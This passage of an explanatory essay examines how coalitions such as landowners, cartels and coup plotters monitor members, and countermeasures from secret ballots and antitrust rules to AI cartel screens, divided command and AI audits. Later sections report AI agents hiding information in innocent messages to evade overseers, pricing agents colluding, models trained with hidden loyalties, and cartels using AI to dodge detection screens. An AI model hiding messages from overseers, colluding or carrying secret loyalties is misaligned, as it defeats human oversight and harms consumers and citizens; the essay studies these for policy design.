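The new ballot can't explain the whole decline, since the right also lost heavily where there were few such workers. The Christian Democrats were winning over rural voters at the time, and another 1958 law banned electoral pacts between parties. The results are also weaker when Baland and Robinson allow for different trends in each province. But the link disappeared, as we would expect if landowners had lost control of their workers' votes.

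Ballot secrecy has to be compulsory. If workers could show how they voted, a landowner could demand to see their ballots and treat any refusal as a disloyal vote. "Ballot selfies", which Wikipedia's *Secret ballot* lists as a challenge to secrecy, bring this problem back. Similarly, a right to private messages gives an official little protection if the ruler can demand to see their phone.

An AI system could also guess how people voted from their messages and friendships. Suppose it flags 30 per cent of the workers who vote against the landowner and 10 per cent of those who don't. If the landowner dismisses everyone it flags, voting against him raises a worker's risk of dismissal by 20 percentage points, which is enough to control the worker in the example. But the landowner would also have to dismiss a tenth of the loyal workers. Baland and Robinson point out that employers can also punish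 political activity they can see, such as demonstrating or joining a union, even when the ballot is secret.

Published election results can reveal votes too. If everyone in a small group votes the same way, the group's total shows how each of them voted. In *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, Morse, Kuriwaki and Lewis studied the 2020 election in Maricopa County, Arizona, which publishes totals by precinct and voting method. These totals revealed at least one choice for about 5 in 10,000 voters. Releasing a record of each ballot would have raised this to 17 in 10,000.

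### Paying voters to stay at home

Parties could still check who had turned up to vote after the ballot became secret. In *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, Cox and Kousser (1981) examined turnout and newspaper reports in New York state from 1870 to 1916. According to Guenther, the newspapers they studied reported that vote buying fell when the secret ballot arrived, while payments to voters who stayed at home rose. *Voter participation in nineteenth century British parliamentary elections* notes that voters paid to abstain also remained easy to monitor in Britain after voting became secret.

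Buying the vote of an opponent's supporter improves a party's margin by two votes, because the opponent loses one and the party gains one. Paying that supporter to stay home improves it by only one. If both cost the same, a secret ballot that moves parties from buying votes to paying people to stay home doubles the price of improving the margin, but it doesn't end corruption.

Researchers disagree about how much secrecy itself changed. *Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* attributes falling turnout in American states more to the design of the new ballots than to secrecy. Aidt and Jensen (2012), in *From Open to Secret Ballot*, argue that rising incomes, education and urbanization had made vote buying uneconomical, which made the secret ballot easier to adopt. If they are right, the reform was partly a result of declining corruption as well as a cause of it.

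The new ballots also excluded people. *Secret ballot protects incumbency advantage* cites Kousser's argument that Democrats in the American South adopted them because many Black and illiterate voters couldn't fill them in properly, which hurt the Republicans.

A coalition that can no longer see one kind of behaviour may switch to controlling another, as New York's parties did. A cartel that couldn't see its members' prices could tell them to close factories or stay out of one another's territories. AI would make this easier if it could check whether they complied from satellite images or shipping records.

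### What competitors may tell each other

Courts can limit a cartel's information by restricting what competitors share. In *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921), hardwood manufacturers that made a third of the country's output sent a central office detailed reports on their stocks, production, shipments, prices and customers. An expert sent back summaries with suggestions about future production and prices. The U.S. Supreme Court found that the purpose and effect were to restrict output and raise prices, and ruled the arrangement illegal.

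In *Sugar Institute v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court considered 15 refiners that supplied 70 to 80 per cent of the country's refined sugar. They had agreed to announce their prices publicly and stick to them until they announced new ones. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, found that the Institute standardised the refiners' business practices so that price cuts were easier to spot, but didn't fix prices or output.

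The Court allowed the refiners to keep announcing prices but not to enforce adherence to them. It also barred them from sharing certain statistics among themselves unless buyers with a legitimate interest in the figures could see them too. This remedy works only if buyers use the information. In Denmark, the authorities published the prices of concrete for everyone to see, and prices rose.

An AI monitor that punished refiners for departing from their announced prices would clearly violate the 1936 ruling. Software that only reads public announcements is harder to object to, even if every firm has a copy, but regulators can restrict the announcements themselves. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a European case in which container shipping companies had publicly signalled future price rises. The European Commission made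 the companies stop publishing non-binding price plans but didn't fine them.

British law also covers information that passes through software. According to the CMA, a firm may break the law by following a program's price recommendations if it can reasonably expect them to draw on a competitor's confidential data, even if nobody has told it that they do. The CMA may also be able to use a market investigation to act against coordination without proving that the firms had an agreement. That could help with tacit collusion, which is hard to tackle under ordinary cartel law.

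### New laws on shared pricing software

American states began passing laws on shared pricing software after the disputes over RealPage. Consumer Reports' *How U.S. States are Tackling Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) counted seven state bills on algorithmic price-fixing in 2024 and 33 by July 2025, 26 of which concerned rents.

New York's ban on setting rents with such algorithms took effect on 15 December 2025 and was the first state law of its kind, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). Several lawsuits are challenging New York's algorithmic pricing laws. Connecticut then banned rent-setting software, with penalties of up to $1 million for a company and $100,000 for an individual (Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut passes state antitrust statute*, 2026). In July 2026, New Jersey became the fourth state to enact a law regulating these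 tools. The law, which takes effect in July 2027, bars landlords from using algorithms or outside companies to coordinate rents (DLA Piper's *From rent to retail*, 2026).

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies in every industry to pricing algorithms that have two or more users and draw on competitors' data (Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*). But using one is illegal only as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another person into adopting its prices, so lawyers quoted by PYMNTS think the law may add little to existing rules. The courts will also have to define "coerces", because the law doesn't (Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*). The law is, however, meant to help plaintiffs get a conspiracy case past its first stage.

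The penalties may be too small to deter large landlords. A landlord with 10,000 flats at $2,000 a month collects $240 million a year. If software raised rents by 1 per cent, the landlord would gain $2.4 million a year, more than a single maximum penalty in Connecticut.

These laws are too new for anyone to know whether they lower rents. They are most likely to affect software that firms buy and use openly. A secret cartel with its own AI monitor is already breaking the law, and another ban won't make it easier to find. California's law also wouldn't reach firms that each run their own software on public prices and learn to match one another's prices without an agreement.

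### Searching for cartels with AI

Authorities can also use AI to look for collusion in data that firms can't easily hide. Statistical screens search prices or bids for suspicious patterns, such as bids unusually close together or firms that seem to take turns winning. Idowu and colleagues review several studies of screens that use machine learning. In one, programs trained on known cartel cases could reliably separate rigged tenders from competitive ones. In another, programs trained in one country could work well in others. In a third, the screens remained useful when only some bidders colluded.

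These results are promising, but programs trained on known cartels may miss cartels that behave differently from the ones authorities have caught. An investigator also needs to know how many honest firms a screen would flag. Suppose bidders have rigged 500 of 10,000 tenders, and a screen flags 80 per cent of the rigged ones and 10 per cent of the rest. It flags 400 rigged tenders and 950 honest ones, so fewer than a third of the tenders it flags are rigged.

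Checking several tenders helps a screen distinguish colluding bidders from honest ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 groups of bidders are colluding, and the authority investigates only groups that the screen flags in each of three tenders. If the screen's errors were independent, the authority would investigate about 26 colluding groups and one honest group. In practice, a few honest suppliers with similar costs might look suspicious every time, so authorities use screens to decide where to investigate rather than as proof of collusion.

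The CMA uses machine learning and AI agents to look for cartels, including bid-rigging in public procurement and collusion by algorithms. It says these tools supplement legal and economic analysis, but it doesn't report how many cartels they have found or how often they raise false alarms.

A fairly small improvement in detection could break up some cartels. In the earlier example of a firm deciding whether to confess, raising the risk of conviction from 20 to 30 per cent made reporting the better choice.

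A cartel could run the same screen on its own bids before submitting them and change any that looked suspicious. The ring in Kumatori usually placed its two lowest bids within 1 per cent of each other, which a simple screen could detect. A cartel could use AI to generate losing bids that looked more natural. Authorities can make this harder by keeping some of their tests secret and combining bids with other evidence, such as invoices and subcontracts. They also have confidential data from many markets, which a single cartel usually lacks.

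### Sealed bids and new competitors

Changing how a market works can reduce what a cartel gains from monitoring. In an open auction with rising bids, members can signal to each other and respond immediately if one of them cheats. Idowu and colleagues note that antitrust specialists often recommend sealed bids for this reason. A member can then submit a better offer than the cartel agreed on and win the contract before the others can react.

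Sealed bids hide cheating from a bidding ring only until the results come out. Kumatori used sealed bids and still had a ring, because every member could see who won and punish a cheat in later auctions. Hiding the winner's identity would prevent this, but it would also make it easier for officials to give contracts to their friends. Combining small contracts into occasional large ones may work better because it raises the gain from cheating once, but it could also shut out small firms that might otherwise compete.

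New competitors hurt a cartel even if its members monitor each other perfectly. Before 2012, France's three main mobile phone companies avoided offering low-cost brands that would take customers from their expensive plans. Idowu and colleagues describe research by Bourreau and colleagues which found that this coordination broke down when a fourth company, Free Mobile, entered the market and the three incumbents responded by launching low-cost brands. This is only one market, but it fits the evidence that new competitors ended real cartels far more often than cheating did.

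AI could help incumbents spot a newcomer early and cut prices wherever the newcomer tries to sell. Authorities would then have to protect newcomers' access to customers, suppliers and essential technology, as well as their legal right to enter. If a few companies controlled the AI services that everyone needed, they might be able to keep competitors out of many markets at once.

### Dividing command over force and the monitor

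Dividing control of armed force is the political equivalent of keeping competitors in business. In the United States, state governors normally command their own National Guard units, although the president can call them into federal service. Dictators also divide their forces, usually to protect themselves from coups. Saudi Arabia's rulers have long kept a National Guard separate from the regular army. Divided command therefore protects whoever is in power, legitimate or not, from a takeover by any one force.

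Dividing automated forces among separate commanders offers little protection if they all use the same AI. Suppose a plotter has a 5 per cent chance of secretly gaining control of any one supplier's system. If one company supplies all the systems, the plotter has a 5 per cent chance of controlling them all. The table shows what happens with three suppliers whose risks are independent.

| What the plotter needs | Chance of success |
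|---|---|
| Any one of the three suppliers | 14% |
| At least two of the three | 0.7% |

Adding suppliers therefore helps only if the others can stop a system that goes wrong. If they do nothing in a crisis, as in Davidson's scenario, more suppliers just give the plotter more places to try. The suppliers could also use the same underlying model or data centre, so the risks may not be independent. The proposal's logic is sound, but nobody has tested it against an attempted coup with AI.

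A state could divide control of surveillance in a similar way. One agency could hold the data, a court could approve each search, and a legislature could receive a record of who had searched for what. This would make it harder for a ruler to use surveillance against allies who might rebel. But a ruler who already controls the system has little reason to share it, so the division would have to be in place before a ruler gains that control.

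The people who run the system also need oversight. Idowu and colleagues note that some regulators rotate their staff so that nobody becomes too close to the firms they regulate. The same practice could make it harder for a ruler to build a loyal group inside a surveillance agency, though the agency would lose experienced staff.

### Rules and audits for AI systems

Developers can train AI systems to refuse to help with a seizure of power. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that forbids them to help any person or group, including Anthropic, gain extreme and illegitimate control over society. Soldiers and officials have sometimes refused to take part in coups, and the rule is meant to make AI refuse too, so that replacing people with machines doesn't remove this obstacle.

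A rule like this is most useful against a plotter who asks openly for help. It is harder to apply when each task looks ordinary. Comparing a firm's invoices with a sales target could serve an honest audit or enforce a cartel's quotas, and tracking officials' meetings could be part of a legitimate corruption inquiry. Someone with full control of a model could also train the rule out of it.

In the earlier experiments with AI sellers, an instruction to avoid collusion worked well, but a chief executive's threat overrode a warning about oversight. Neither experiment tested whether a model would refuse to help with a coup.

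Audits could check a model for loyalties that the developer's published rules don't mention. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. This suggests that outside auditors need much more access than ordinary customers have.

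Finding a secret loyalty in an AI model could be harder in a real company. The plotter might control what the auditors saw, or train the model to act on its loyalty only in a rare situation. Retesting old copies of the model with better methods might expose the loyalty, but perhaps too late. A law could require independent audits before the armed forces used an AI system, although a government planning to abuse it might appoint friendly auditors.

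### Antitrust methods for groups of AI agents

Idowu and colleagues propose adapting the main methods used against human collusion to AI agents. An operator could lower the score of an agent that colluded, cut off its access to tools or communication channels, or exclude it from the market. The first agent to report collusion could receive immunity, and dedicated whistleblower agents could watch the others.

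Only a few of these ideas have evidence behind them. In one simulation the paper describes, pricing programs learned to collude, but the collusion almost disappeared when the researchers imposed a large enough penalty on any program that charged more than the market average. In a real market, such a penalty could also punish an honest seller with a better product or higher costs.

Punishing an AI agent raises problems that don't arise with a firm. It can be hard to tell which agent caused the collusion, or whether any of them intended it. An operator could also replace a banned agent with a slightly altered copy. Fining the company that uses the agents would avoid this second problem, but may seem unfair if the company never told them to collude.

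Leniency may also work badly against copies of the same AI model. It works on human conspirators largely because each fears that another will confess first. Copies might all make the same choice and trust each other to stay silent. They could just as easily all confess, so leniency needs testing on them before anyone relies on it.

AI agents can also hide messages in ordinary text. The CMA cites an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. Even an overseer who read every message could miss this. Limiting how often agents communicate, or having another system rewrite their messages, might help but could also disrupt useful cooperation.

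### Secrecy for dissenters and for plotters

Many of these measures conflict because secrecy protects both people who resist a harmful coalition and people who are forming one. An engineer can use encrypted messages to tell the authorities about a secret loyalty, and an executive can use them to create one. Weakening encryption to catch plotters would also make it easier for a ruler to watch allies and citizens.

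One way to reduce the conflict is to give more secrecy to people with little power than to people with a lot. Citizens in democracies vote in secret, while elected officials usually vote in public so that citizens can judge them, as Wikipedia notes. But public votes also let party leaders and donors check whether a legislator has kept a promise. In the United States, congressional leaders sometimes force votes on controversial issues to embarrass their opponents, according to Kellogg Insight's *Happy Voters or Happy Outcomes?* (2014).

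A secret ballot lets someone make a single choice without fear but doesn't help them organise with others, so it is of little use to plotters, who need to recruit people and coordinate their actions. Private communication helps both voters and plotters much more. Protecting only ballots and confidential reports to a court is therefore safer than protecting all communication, but it won't be enough where the ruler controls the courts and the elections.

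As another compromise, a government could publish bids or details of officials' meetings after a delay, so that the public could check them but a coalition couldn't respond immediately. This might disrupt large cartels that need to detect cheating quickly. It would do much less against small groups such as the Danish concrete makers, which can tolerate long delays in detecting it.
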